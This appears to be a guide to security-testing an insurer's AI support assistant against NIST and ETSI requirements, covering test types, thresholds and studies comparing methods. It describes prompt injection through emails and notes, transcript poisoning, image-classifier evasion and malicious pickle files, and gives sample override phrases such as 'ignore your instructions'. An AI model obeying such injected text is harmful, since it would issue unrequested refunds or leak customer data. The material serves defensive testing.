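# Testing AI models against security requirements: choosing the tests, automating regression checks and knowing when to retest

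## What is tested, by which methods, and what the standards ask

Security testing of an AI model checks whether an attacker can make the model, or the software around it, do what its owner has forbidden. Much of this is ordinary software testing. A customer-service chatbot, for example, runs on servers and depends on passwords, permissions and code libraries, any of which can have security holes. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from the observation that AI systems inherit much of the risk of any other digital system. AI systems also have weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

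In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules as code that a reviewer can read, such as a line that checks a refund against a limit. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can reliably find such a rule by reading them. Booth and colleagues point out that the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, the stages that developers find hardest to track, and that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly. A tester therefore learns what the model does mainly by running it.

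Running a security test once is rarely enough. A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail and would then normally record a pass.

The most awkward difference from ordinary software is that a language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and any attached document as one run of text, so a sentence in the document can work as an instruction. In a mail program, by contrast, no sentence in an email can change what the program is allowed to do unless the program has a bug. Booth and colleagues describe language models as blurring the traditional boundary between code and data. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model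 follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, an email or the result of a tool, so the attacker never has to talk to the model.

### The model, the system and an example

The model is the trained network, whether the owner holds it as a file of weights or reaches it through a provider's interface. The system is the model together with its prompts, filters, data sources, tools, access controls and servers. Test results for one do not carry over to the other. A system whose model resists 99 injections out of 100 can still be unsafe if the one that succeeds can transfer money. An easily manipulated model may do little harm if the system gives it no sensitive data and no means of taking action.

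Suppose an insurer runs a customer support assistant built on a language model. Every month, the insurer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data, in this case transcripts of support conversations. The assistant also uses retrieval, which means that the software fetches documents, here policy texts and customers' emails, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The assistant can read claim records and issue small refunds. A separate model, an image classifier, flags claim photographs that appear altered.

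Each of these features gives an attacker a way in. A customer can send an email containing an indirect prompt injection and wait for the assistant to fetch it. An attacker can also hold many odd conversations with the assistant so that the transcripts become part of next month's training data. This is data poisoning, which means planting data in a training set or document store to change how the model behaves. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), defines data poisoning more narrowly, covering only training datasets, so a false policy text planted in the insurer's document store would fall outside its definition. The classifier faces evasion, in which an attacker changes an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it, for instance by adding faint noise to a doctored photograph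 so that it passes as genuine. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST catalogue of attacks and mitigations, includes both poisoning and evasion among its keywords. NIST is taking comments on the draft, which concentrates on AI agents, until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

### The kinds of test

The insurer has several methods to choose from, and they answer different questions.

- A unit test checks one part on its own, such as a filter, a model file or a permission rule. The tester asks the claims database for another customer's record, using the assistant's credentials and no model at all, and expects a refusal.
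- An integration test checks that parts joined as in production keep a requirement that none of them can keep alone. The tester plants a refund instruction in an email, lets the assistant retrieve it, and checks that the filter, the model and the refund service between them pay out nothing.
- A use case test is a run through a realistic task, to see that the system does its job and that its defences do not block honest users. A customer who is owed a refund writes an angry message full of words like "fraud" and "override", and should still get the money.
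- An adversarial test is a measured test with inputs made to cause a security failure. The tester takes 200 doctored photographs that the classifier has caught, alters each one slightly, and counts how many now get through.
- A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope, to find and exploit weaknesses in the whole system. Hired testers receive one customer account and two weeks to reach other customers' claims, and a badly configured web server serves them as well as a weakness in the model.
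- Red teaming is an open-ended exercise in which people or automated attackers pursue a harmful goal by any agreed route. The goal might be to extract money from the insurer, and the team may combine poisoned transcripts, injected emails and altered photographs to get it.

Almost any of these tests can serve as a regression test, which the team reruns after a change to see whether something that used to work has broken. For example, if May's model resisted a certain set of malicious emails, the insurer sends the same emails to June's model.

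Authors disagree about these terms, most of all about red teaming. Some count all adversarial testing as red teaming. Booth and colleagues come close to this in their glossary, which defines AI red-teaming as an organised search, by testing, for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often carried out with the developers and in a controlled setting. The test with the 200 photographs is red teaming by that definition, and the penetration test arguably is too. Yet in their testing task they list red teaming, penetration testing and adversarial testing as separate items. The narrower senses are more useful in a test plan. A measured test yields a rate that the insurer can compare from month to month, while an open-ended exercise finds attack routes that nobody had thought of. If the plan puts both under one name, the insurer can easily end up paying for only one.

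### What NIST recommends

NIST Special Publication 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, supplements the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's general list of practices for writing secure software, with AI-specific advice for individual tasks. Each added item is labelled R for a recommendation (something the organisation should do), C for a consideration (something it should consider doing) or N for a note. Two tasks under practice PW.8, on testing executable code, cover security tests, and both have high priority.

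Task PW.8.1 is about the choice of tests. The organisation is to determine whether it should test executable code for vulnerabilities that earlier reviews, analysis or testing did not find and, if so, which types of test it should use. Booth and colleagues attach two items to this:

- Recommendation R1: "Include AI models in code testing policies and guidelines." The item then names forms of testing that an organisation can use for models: unit, integration, penetration, use case and adversarial testing, and red teaming.
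- Consideration C1: the organisation should consider having its development pipeline run tests automatically, as part of regression testing, "where possible".

Task PW.8.2 is about carrying the tests out. The organisation scopes, designs and performs them, documents the results, and records and triages every issue and proposed remedy in the development team's workflow or issue tracker. Here both additions are recommendations:

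- Recommendation R1: test all AI models for vulnerabilities, following the organisation's own code testing policies or guidelines.
- Recommendation R2: "Retest AI models when they are retrained or new data sources are added."

R1 lists six methods that an organisation "can" use, so a team that ran only unit tests on its model would not contradict it. The item on automated regression testing is weaker still, because it is a consideration and is qualified by "where possible". However, in a later task on finding vulnerabilities after release (RV.1.2), Booth and colleagues recommend scanning and testing models frequently, mainly by automated means. A team could hardly follow that advice without having already automated its tests. None of this binds a private company. Booth and colleagues offer the whole set as a starting point and expect organisations to adapt or omit items according to risk.

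Recommendation R2 names only two events, retraining and new data sources, which leaves gaps that matter in practice. It omits rewritten system prompts, new tools and a provider's replacement of the model behind its interface, all of which can change behaviour just as much. The glossary also does not define "data source". In a guideline about developing models, the phrase most naturally means a source of training data, but the insurer would be wise to include sources used for retrieval, because opening a new email folder to retrieval gives attackers a new channel even if the weights stay the same. There is also a case for retesting an unchanged system, because attackers' methods change. In June, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating.

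NIST has been revising the general framework that its AI supplement builds on. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of 17 December 2025, proposes two new practices, one on continuous improvement of an organisation's processes and one on robust and reliable updates. Slides from NIST listed PW.8.2 among the tasks with reworded and additional examples, and gave 31 March 2026 as the date for the final text. Version 1.2 appears to remain a draft, since NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, updated on 13 April 2026, still presented version 1.1 as the final one. The AI supplement, final since 26 July 2024, shows no sign of revision. It is still in use, since NIST plans to draw on it for a series of "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

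### What ETSI requires

The European standard, EN 304 223, separates obligation from advice more sharply. In ETSI's drafting language "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet if it wants to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation. The duties fall on two main parties. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator embeds or deploys one in its own infrastructure, or maintains it there. The provisions that bear on testing are these:

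| Provision | Who | Force | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers | shall | Ensure that every model, application and system they release to operators or end-users has gone through testing as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | System Operators | shall | Test before deployment, with support from Developers |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | should | Use independent security testers whose skills fit the system |
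| 5.2.5-3 | Developers | should | Share findings with System Operators, to inform the operators' own tests |
| 5.2.5-4 | Developers | should | Evaluate outputs to ensure that operators and end-users cannot reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developers | should | Evaluate outputs to ensure that they give operators and end-users no unintended influence over the system |
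| 5.2.3-3 | Both | shall | Re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developers | should | Treat a major system update as a new version of the model, with new security testing and evaluation |

Anyone who wants to conform must therefore run the first test, but repeating the tests after a major update is only recommended. ETSI does not define "major". Some related duties are stricter. Whenever anyone introduces or updates a setting or configuration option, the parties must address the resulting risks in their threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and how (5.1.3-1.1). Data and inputs must be checked and sanitised again when developers revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1), which seems to cover monthly fine-tuning on transcripts.

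Whether the insurer must retest its assistant every month depends on how one reads two of these provisions together. If June's fine-tuned model is an update of May's, 5.4.1-2 applies, but it uses "should" and covers only major updates. June's model is also a new file of weights that the insurer releases to its customers, and 5.2.5-1 uses "shall" and covers all released models. The second reading is safer and agrees with NIST's R2, which makes no exception for small amounts of retraining.

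### Who has to test

Under ETSI's definitions the insurer is both a Developer and a System Operator, because it adapts a model by fine-tuning it and then deploys the result. Every row of the table therefore applies to it. The company that trained the original model is also a Developer and has its own duty to test before release. Even so, 5.2.3-3 requires the insurer to re-run evaluations on any released model it means to use. The company's results can still save the insurer work, and if the company follows 5.2.5-3, the insurer will at least see what the earlier testers found.

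Booth and colleagues divide the field differently, into producers of models, producers of systems and acquirers of systems, and expect these parties to share responsibility for every testing task. They suggest that an acquirer agree with the other parties on who performs each task and how each party will attest that it was done. For an insurer that buys a model through a provider's interface, such an agreement may be the only way to learn when the provider has changed the model.

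Booth and colleagues wrote for generative AI and large general-purpose models, which don't include the insurer's image classifier, a small network that sorts photographs into altered and genuine. ETSI's scope covers systems that incorporate any kind of deep neural network, so the European provisions apply to a classifier built on one. The insurer can still apply PW.8.1 and PW.8.2 to its classifier, and has good reason to, because altered photographs cost it money.

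Neither document contains a pass mark. An insurer that has followed every provision in the table still has to decide how many of those 200 altered photographs may get through, and whether even one wrongly paid refund counts as a failure. Booth and colleagues leave each organisation to set these criteria and the security requirements behind them. A security requirement is a written statement of what must not happen, or must always hold, when someone attacks the system. The insurer writes five, R1 to R5, before it chooses any tests.

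## From security requirements to a list of tests

The insurer derives its requirements from threat modelling, then derives its tests from those requirements. It starts by listing what an attacker might want and every way outside text or data enters the system. The labels R1 to R5 below refer to the insurer's own requirements and are unrelated to the labels on NIST's recommendations.

### Assets, routes and attackers

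The assets are the customers' claim records, the refund money, the ability to send messages in the insurer's name, the training transcripts, the model files and the classifier's verdicts on photographs.

The routes take longer to list. Customers type into the chat window and upload photographs. Anyone can send an email, with or without an attachment. Staff add policy texts to the document store. Repair garages write notes into claim records, which the assistant reads whenever it looks up a claim. The monthly fine-tuning uses support transcripts, and the insurer downloads the original model. *AI security testing*, a guide in the AI Exchange of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises testers to list every external input surface before testing, including the outputs of tools. A team could easily overlook the garage notes because they come from the insurer's own database.

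Next the insurer works out who can reach which route:

- An outsider with no account can only send emails.
- A customer can also chat, upload photographs and, through the transcripts, influence next month's model.
- A garage can write into the claim records of the cars it repairs.
- An employee with upload rights can change a policy text.
- Someone who has broken into a supplier can alter a model file before the insurer downloads it.

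An attacker's access also determines how to run the test. The Exchange advises testers to plant false documents through access an attacker would realistically have, such as a shared-drive upload or a comment on a support ticket. A tester who pastes the malicious text into the prompt bypasses the document parser, the filter and the search index, and learns little about whether a real email would get through.

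### From a vague requirement to a testable one

With these lists in hand, the insurer writes its requirements:

- **R1:** No customer receives another customer's data.
- **R2:** Text in a document or email never triggers a refund or a message that the user did not ask for.
- **R3:** The system loads only verified model files and approved data.
- **R4:** Nobody can draw training transcripts out of the model.
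- **R5:** Small edits to an altered photograph rarely get it passed as genuine.

Most of these requirements describe a harm without specifying the attacker's technique. R1, for example, covers both prompt injection and guessing a claim number.

Suppose that R2 had instead read "the assistant must resist prompt injection". One tester could type twenty well-known attacks into the chat window, watch them all fail and report a pass. Another could get the assistant to answer one question in rhyme and report a failure. Neither would be wrong, because the sentence doesn't settle what counts. To make it testable, the insurer has to fix five things:

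1. **The attacker** is an outsider with no account who knows how the assistant works and has read the published attacks.
2. **The route** is the body or attachment of an email that the assistant retrieves in the normal way.
3. **The harm** is a payment by the refund service, or a message from the mail server, that the user did not ask for.
4. **The number of tries** is 3,000, made up of 300 malicious emails run ten times each.
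5. **The tolerated rate** is zero for actual payments and messages. The model may attempt one in at most 1% of runs, provided that another control blocks it.

The tester can check for the harm in the logs of the refund service and the mail server. The Exchange recommends this kind of check when an attack has downstream effects, because it typically works better than scanning the model's output. An assistant can say it issued a refund when it didn't, or issue one without mentioning it.

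An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, means little unless the tester also reports how many tries the attacker had. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to break 30 deliberately vulnerable language-model applications on a public hacking platform. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on.

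The Exchange bases the tolerated rate on a judgement about how severe the harm is and how likely someone is to attempt the attack, neither of which can be derived from the test itself. It also warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome merely because testers seldom see it. The insurer can tolerate accepting an occasional doctored photograph, since it loses only the payout on one claim, but it can't undo the disclosure of a stranger's medical details. Even if the threshold is zero, testing can't prove that the system meets it, since 3,000 clean runs would still be compatible with a true rate of almost one in a thousand.

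### The test plan

The insurer goes through the other requirements in the same way and arrives at this plan. The thresholds are its own choices.

| Requirement | Tests | Pass threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: no customer receives another's data | Unit tests of the permission rules in the claims database and document search; integration test; penetration test | No record returned in 1,000 requests with the wrong customer's credentials; no disclosure in the other tests | Claims data team |
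| R2: text in a document or email triggers no unrequested refund or message | Integration test with a static attack set; adversarial test with adaptive attacks; red teaming; use case test | No unrequested refund or message in 3,000 runs of the static set, and attempts by the model in at most 30; none from 20 adaptive attacks with up to 100 revisions each; at least 196 of 200 honest refund requests completed | Assistant team, with outside testers for the adaptive attacks and red teaming |
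| R3: only verified model files and approved data | Unit tests of the loading software; integration test of the monthly fine-tuning | All 40 tampered or unapproved files refused; all 20 approved files loaded | Machine learning team |
| R4: no training transcripts drawn out | Adversarial test | None of 50 invented transcripts, planted in the training data, recovered in 200 tries each | Machine learning team, with the privacy officer |
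| R5: small edits rarely get an altered photograph passed | Adversarial test; use case test | At most 10 of 200 altered photographs passed, with up to 100 edited versions of each; at most 10 of 500 genuine photographs flagged | Fraud team |

In penetration testing and red teaming, any confirmed route to a forbidden harm counts as a failure, and the owner has to fix it.

The insurer enforces R1 mainly outside the model, so it tests R1 mainly there too. A permission rule in ordinary code gives the same answer each time, so the insurer can realistically require zero failures. The Exchange recommends querying the document index directly with different users' credentials. If the search returns a document that the user isn't allowed to see, the test fails even if the model doesn't use it, because "the data has already left the trust boundary". A rule that exists only in the system prompt is not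 a reliable safeguard, since an injected instruction can override it. The plan still includes integration and penetration tests because data can leak even when the permission rules are correct, for example if a cache serves one customer's answer to another.

No permission rule can enforce R2, because the assistant is allowed to issue refunds and whether the user asked for a particular one depends on the conversation. The insurer can add a confirmation button, but an injected email might make the assistant describe the payment misleadingly so that the customer clicks. R2 therefore depends heavily on how the model responds to hostile text, and attackers will reword that text until something works. Testing R2 requires both a static attack set, which is a fixed list of known attacks used for every system, and adaptive attacks, which the tester revises against the insurer's particular defences.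 The use case test checks that the assistant still issues legitimate refunds, since an assistant that refused every refund would pass all the attack tests.

R3 is narrower than it looks. A transcript of a real conversation comes from an approved source and can still carry poison. The Exchange has a place for this problem in its division of the work into three strategies:

- Conventional security testing looks for weaknesses of the kind that any software can have. It covers most of R1 and R3.
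- Model performance validation runs the model on a set of normal inputs with known acceptable outputs. For security purposes, it serves to detect whether poisoning has permanently altered the model's behaviour.
- AI security testing simulates attacks on the model, as the insurer does for R2, R4 and R5.

The insurer therefore supplements the integration test for R3 with a validation run after each month's fine-tuning. The run will catch poisoning that makes the model worse at ordinary work, but it will probably miss a hidden behaviour that appears only when someone types a secret phrase.

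R4 is hard to test because it says "nobody", which no finite test can establish. Testers can instead count how many claim numbers they recover from planted transcripts about invented customers. If they can recover an invented number, they could presumably recover a real one too. Recovering none is weaker evidence, because the result depends on how well the testers tried.

R5 needs definitions of "small" and "rarely". The table sets "rarely" at 5%. For "small", the Exchange suggests limiting how far the input may differ from the original, measured for example by the number of changed pixels, the largest change to any one pixel, or how similar the two images look to people. The insurer allows each pixel to change by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps. It also requires that the edit survive the compression on its upload page, because a fraudster can't use an edit that compression removes.

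The insurer must also decide how much the fraudster knows. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate which edits will work, while one who sees only its outputs must search by trial and error, or train a substitute model and hope that edits that fool the substitute also fool the original. In the Exchange's example, a model estimates a horse's age from a picture. The testers rule out theft of the weights as very unlikely, and a search using only the model's outputs finds nothing harmful. They then train a substitute on an available database of horse pictures and find an edit that causes unacceptable harm in the real model, so the model fails the test. A fraudster could collect genuine and doctored photographs of dented cars to train a substitute in the same way, so the insurer includes a substitute model in its test.

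### Evidence that one method is not enough

The plan contains six kinds of test, and a manager might ask whether one good kind would be enough. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have applied several testing methods to the same program and compared the results.

Austin's 2011 thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, which includes the paper *One Technique Is Not Enough* written with Laurie Williams, compared four techniques on two medical records systems. In manual penetration testing, people probe the system, either by instinct and experience (exploratory) or by following a written test plan (systematic). Automated penetration testing sends hostile inputs to a running system, and static analysis uses a program to search the source code for suspicious patterns. Static analysis found 1,371 genuine vulnerabilities. The two manual techniques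 found 5 and 6 of these, and automated penetration testing found 5. Static analysis and automated testing each found many database injection flaws, but not the same ones. Static analysis could not find any of the audit problems, such as missing log entries, that made up most of the systematic testers' results.

On one of the systems, however, the systematic test plan uncovered everything the exploratory testers had found. Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013), in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third medical system and again found that no single technique discovered every type of vulnerability. They recommended using at least systematic manual penetration testing and static analysis.

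In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), Elder, Zahan and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Five researchers and 63 students from a graduate security course supplied the data. The hourly rates come from student teams, who applied some of the techniques to only part of the system.

| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | More severe | Found by no other technique | Found per hour |
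|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual penetration testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual penetration testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated penetration testing | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Only 30 of 1,033 distinct vulnerabilities turned up under more than one technique. A team that relied on static analysis would have had by far the longest list but missed most of the severe problems.

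The studies disagree about which technique is the most efficient. In Austin's thesis, automated penetration testing found 71 vulnerabilities per hour on one system and 22 on the other, while exploratory testing found 0.4 and none. Elder and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The difference may be partly due to counting, because their automated tools raised about 34 genuine alerts for every distinct vulnerability, and they suspect that the earlier work counted each alert separately. Their exploratory testing also involved 62 students spending three hours each. Findings per hour are therefore a poor basis for choosing a technique, but the small overlap between techniques appears in both studies regardless of how vulnerabilities were counted.

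It is less certain how far these results apply to AI. All four systems were medical records software with source code that a tool could read, and a model's weights contain nothing comparable for static analysis to read. The results apply fairly directly to the insurer's refund service, filters and permission rules, which are ordinary code. The evidence for the model is weaker. Mulla and colleagues found that users who automated at least some of their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But the users chose their own method, and those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or persistent. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attackers were faster. Each challenge also had a set goal, so the comparison can't show whether people and scripts would find different weaknesses in an unfamiliar system.

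*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering that question. It tests four scanners, programs that send attack prompts to a model and judge the replies, against four language models. The scanners' roughly 35 attack types overlapped only partly, and only one scanner, PyRIT, offered attacks that span several turns of conversation. The scanners also made errors in detecting successful attacks, at a rate of up to 37%. These were versions from late 2024 and the tools have changed since, but a team that buys one scanner still gets only that supplier's selection of attacks and definition of success. Tools for image classifiers are even more specialised. In the Exchange's review, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers four of the fifteen threats, including evasion but neither form of prompt injection.

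### Checking the plan against threat lists

The insurer's list of requirements may have gaps. If the insurer has already done its own threat modelling, it can look for them with little effort by comparing the requirements with published threat lists. For instance, it would recheck R5 and R3 on reaching evasion and poisoning in NIST's catalogue.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* in August. Going by SC Media's list of the categories, six of the ten at least partly match something in the insurer's plan. Prompt injection and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) correspond to R2, and sensitive information disclosure corresponds to R1 and R4. Supply chain risks and poisoning fall under R3. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations used in document search, relate to R1.

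The remaining four match none of the insurer's requirements. They are unbounded consumption, where an attacker runs up the insurer's computing bill; misinformation; exposure of hidden context such as the system prompt; and improper output handling, where a browser runs code contained in the assistant's answer. The requirements also leave a gap under prompt injection. R2 covers text in documents and emails, but a customer could type instructions into the chat that get the assistant to give a refund the customer isn't owed. This would not break R2, because the customer did ask for the refund.

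The check also reveals gaps in the list. None of OWASP's ten categories corresponds to R5, because the list concerns language models and the photographs go to an image classifier. An insurer that had started from the list would have had no test for R5. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) includes instability under change among its six risk categories. This covers a system that passes its tests and later degrades because a provider has updated the model or someone has edited the documents. The OWASP list has no such category, perhaps because this risk doesn't require an attacker.

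MITRE ATLAS is a public knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS techniques to find the chokepoints attackers rely on. The insurer can do the same on paper. Every route to an unrequested refund, whether it starts in an email or a garage note, has to pass through a call to the refund service, so a test at that point is more useful than another dozen variants of the email. ATLAS may also supply ready-made tests. In May, MITRE (2026) described attack scenarios that included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code planned for public release.

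### What counts as coverage

Ticking off every category in such a list does not make the plan complete, because each category covers far more than any test of it can. The insurer could tick "prompt injection" after typing a few attacks into the chat window, without testing any by email. Zhou treats each category as a separate test objective but points out that the categories can overlap and that one incident often spans several. Separate tests of transcripts and emails might both pass and still miss an attack that combines a poisoned transcript with an injected email.

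A category's rank also doesn't show how much testing it deserves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents. This top-ranked risk is irrelevant to the insurer's image classifier.

The Exchange proposes a more demanding standard, in which the team defines its minimum coverage before testing starts, stating which parts of the system it will test, to what depth and with how many attacks. A tick against a requirement doesn't show how deeply it was tested. For example, a model that resists a single hostile message may give way over a long conversation, so the Exchange wants separate tests for each. It also wants tests that place malicious text in documents the search ranks low, as well as in those it ranks first. The team reports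 whatever it leaves out because, in the Exchange's words, "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety".

The 300 malicious emails for R2 cover message bodies and attachments. Instructions planted in policy texts and garage notes can lead to the same harm, so the insurer wants to repeat the test with those. Suppose it can do this for the policy texts but not for the garage notes, because the privacy officer had all free text removed from the test copy of the claims database. The insurer then records a finding against R2, stating that garage notes are untested, that the possible harm is an unrequested refund or message, and that the assistant team owns the finding. Without this record, a manager who reads "R2: passed" would assume that the notes are safe. The assistant team can then add invented notes to the test database or stop the assistant from reading garage notes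 until it has done so.

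## Unit tests: checking each part on its own

The insurer unit-tests some parts that have only one right output for a given input. For example, the software that loads the model must refuse a tampered file every time, so a single acceptance is a bug. Other parts are trained models, which are expected to make some errors. These include the assistant's language model and the filter, a small classifier that scores each incoming message for signs of injected instructions. For these parts, the tester runs many inputs and compares the failure rate with a threshold. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025) says testers should measure probabilities because one unexpected result from a machine-learning system is not necessarily a failure.

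The insurer should keep the two kinds of test separate. A team used to a few failures in the filter's results can easily start to ignore failures in the loader's.

### Checks on the model file

The simplest check for R3, which permits only verified model files, compares hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte gives a different hash. If the insurer records the hash when it approves a model, it can later tell whether the file has changed. A hash doesn't show who made the file, though. An attacker who breaks into the supplier's download page can replace both the model and the hash listed beside it.

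A digital signature makes this much harder. The supplier signs with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in a package, including the weights and configuration files, and signs the whole list once. Booth and colleagues recommend that producers supply hashes or signatures and that anyone who acquires a model verify its integrity and origin before use. A valid signature shows only that the key holder released these exact files, so it will still be valid if the supplier trained the model on poisoned data.

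The insurer's plan calls for 40 files that the loader must refuse and 20 that it must load. The 40 could consist of ten with one changed byte, ten signed with the wrong key, ten from packages with a missing or swapped file, and ten containing hidden code. The 20 good files are needed because a loader that refused everything would pass the other 40 tests.

Hidden code is a danger because many models come as pickle files, Python's native format for saving objects. Python rebuilds the object by following instructions in the file, and these can call almost any function, including one that runs system commands. Loading the file can therefore run an attacker's code. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, and tested four defences on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Scanners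 look for functions listed as dangerous, while restricted loaders permit only functions listed as safe.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall, the researchers' own tool | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

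Five of ModelScan's nine misses used functions that were not on its list of known dangers, a weakness of any such list. The restricted loaders missed nothing but rejected many good models, which also weakens security. Kellas and colleagues found that some software libraries switch off the weights-only loader because their own models won't load with it.

The insurer can avoid this trade-off by accepting only SafeTensors, a format that stores weights and no instructions. Booth and colleagues suggest considering safer formats of this kind. However, Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of well-known models that came with an extra pickle file of training settings, so the loader has to check every file in the package. To test this, the insurer takes a package of SafeTensors weights and adds a pickle file whose hidden code only creates an empty file on the disk. The test passes if the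 loader rejects the package and the empty file never appears. The tester has to check for the empty file because a loader could run the code before reporting an error.

### Output and refund limits

The assistant's answers appear in a web page, where a browser may treat some text as code. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning to the browser, so that it displays the text instead of running it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output for the place where it will be used. The tester can check this without a model by passing a fixed string containing a short script to the display function and confirming that the script appears on the page as plain text. Emails and database queries have different special characters, so each needs its own test. A script running in an employee's browser could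 read claim records, so these tests also support R1.

Refund limits can also be tested without the model. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending crafted calls straight to the layer that controls access. Suppose that the assistant may refund up to £50 per claim. The tester logs in as an invented customer, Anna, and sends the refund service these calls:

| Call | Right response |
|---|---|
| £50.00 on Anna's claim | Pay |
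| £50.01 on Anna's claim | Refuse |
| Minus £20.00 on Anna's claim | Refuse |
| £20.00 on another customer's claim | Refuse |
| £30.00 on Anna's claim, sent twice | Pay once, then refuse |
| £500.00 on Anna's claim, with a note that a manager has approved it | Refuse |

The first three rows follow ordinary practice. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) recommends testing invalid inputs and boundary values, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. The fourth and sixth rows matter more for an AI system, because the model writes the claim number and the note, and an email containing injected instructions can influence both. The service must therefore take the customer's identity from the login session and the manager's approval from a separate record. The fifth row catches a service that checks each payment but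 not their total.

Suppose the developers had put the limit only in the system prompt, as "never refund more than £50". The model would probably follow this rule in almost every ordinary conversation, and a tester who asked for £500 in the chat would see a refusal. But the model receives the rule in the same text as any retrieved email, and no program compares the amount with 50. If the model acts on a claim in an email that a supervisor has raised the limit, the refund service receives a well-formed request for £500 and pays it. The direct call in the last row would expose the problem immediately.

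OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns against using the system prompt as a security control, and OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that downstream systems authorise every request themselves. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app developers the same advice. It is still worth telling the model about the limit so that it doesn't promise customers money they won't get.

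### Tests that sample behaviour

For the filter and the language model, the tester needs a way to produce many inputs and decide what counts as a failure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted ideas from software testing into a method called CheckList. The user lists the capabilities a language model needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The researchers tested products including Google's service for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

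- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers, often generated from a template. On one set of negated sentences such as "I didn't love the food", Google's service failed 76.4% of the time. The insurer could combine five ways of saying "ignore your instructions" with 20 demands for money to get 100 messages that the filter should flag.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and expects the same answer. Switching place names changed the service's verdict in 20.8% of cases. The insurer takes malicious emails that the filter flags, changes the customer's name or adds a typing error, and expects the filter to flag them again.
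- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect should go only one way. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it seem more positive, but additions of this kind did so in 34.6% of cases. The insurer adds a demand for a refund to honest emails and checks that the filter's suspicion score doesn't fall.

These failure rates are out of date, but the method is still useful. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

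The second and third kinds of test draw on metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce outputs that are related in the expected way, instead of comparing each output with a right answer. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example that a number and its negative have the same square. A tester can catch a faulty squaring program by comparing its results for the two numbers, without knowing the correct answer for either. For language, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the predicted sentiment.

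The approach suits the assistant because an email has no single correct summary. The tester asks the model to summarise an honest email, then the same email with a refund instruction added. The summaries may differ, but the model should not request a refund in either run. The test software records any requests without carrying them out. Both runs should produce the same list, so the tester doesn't have to judge whether the summaries mean the same thing.

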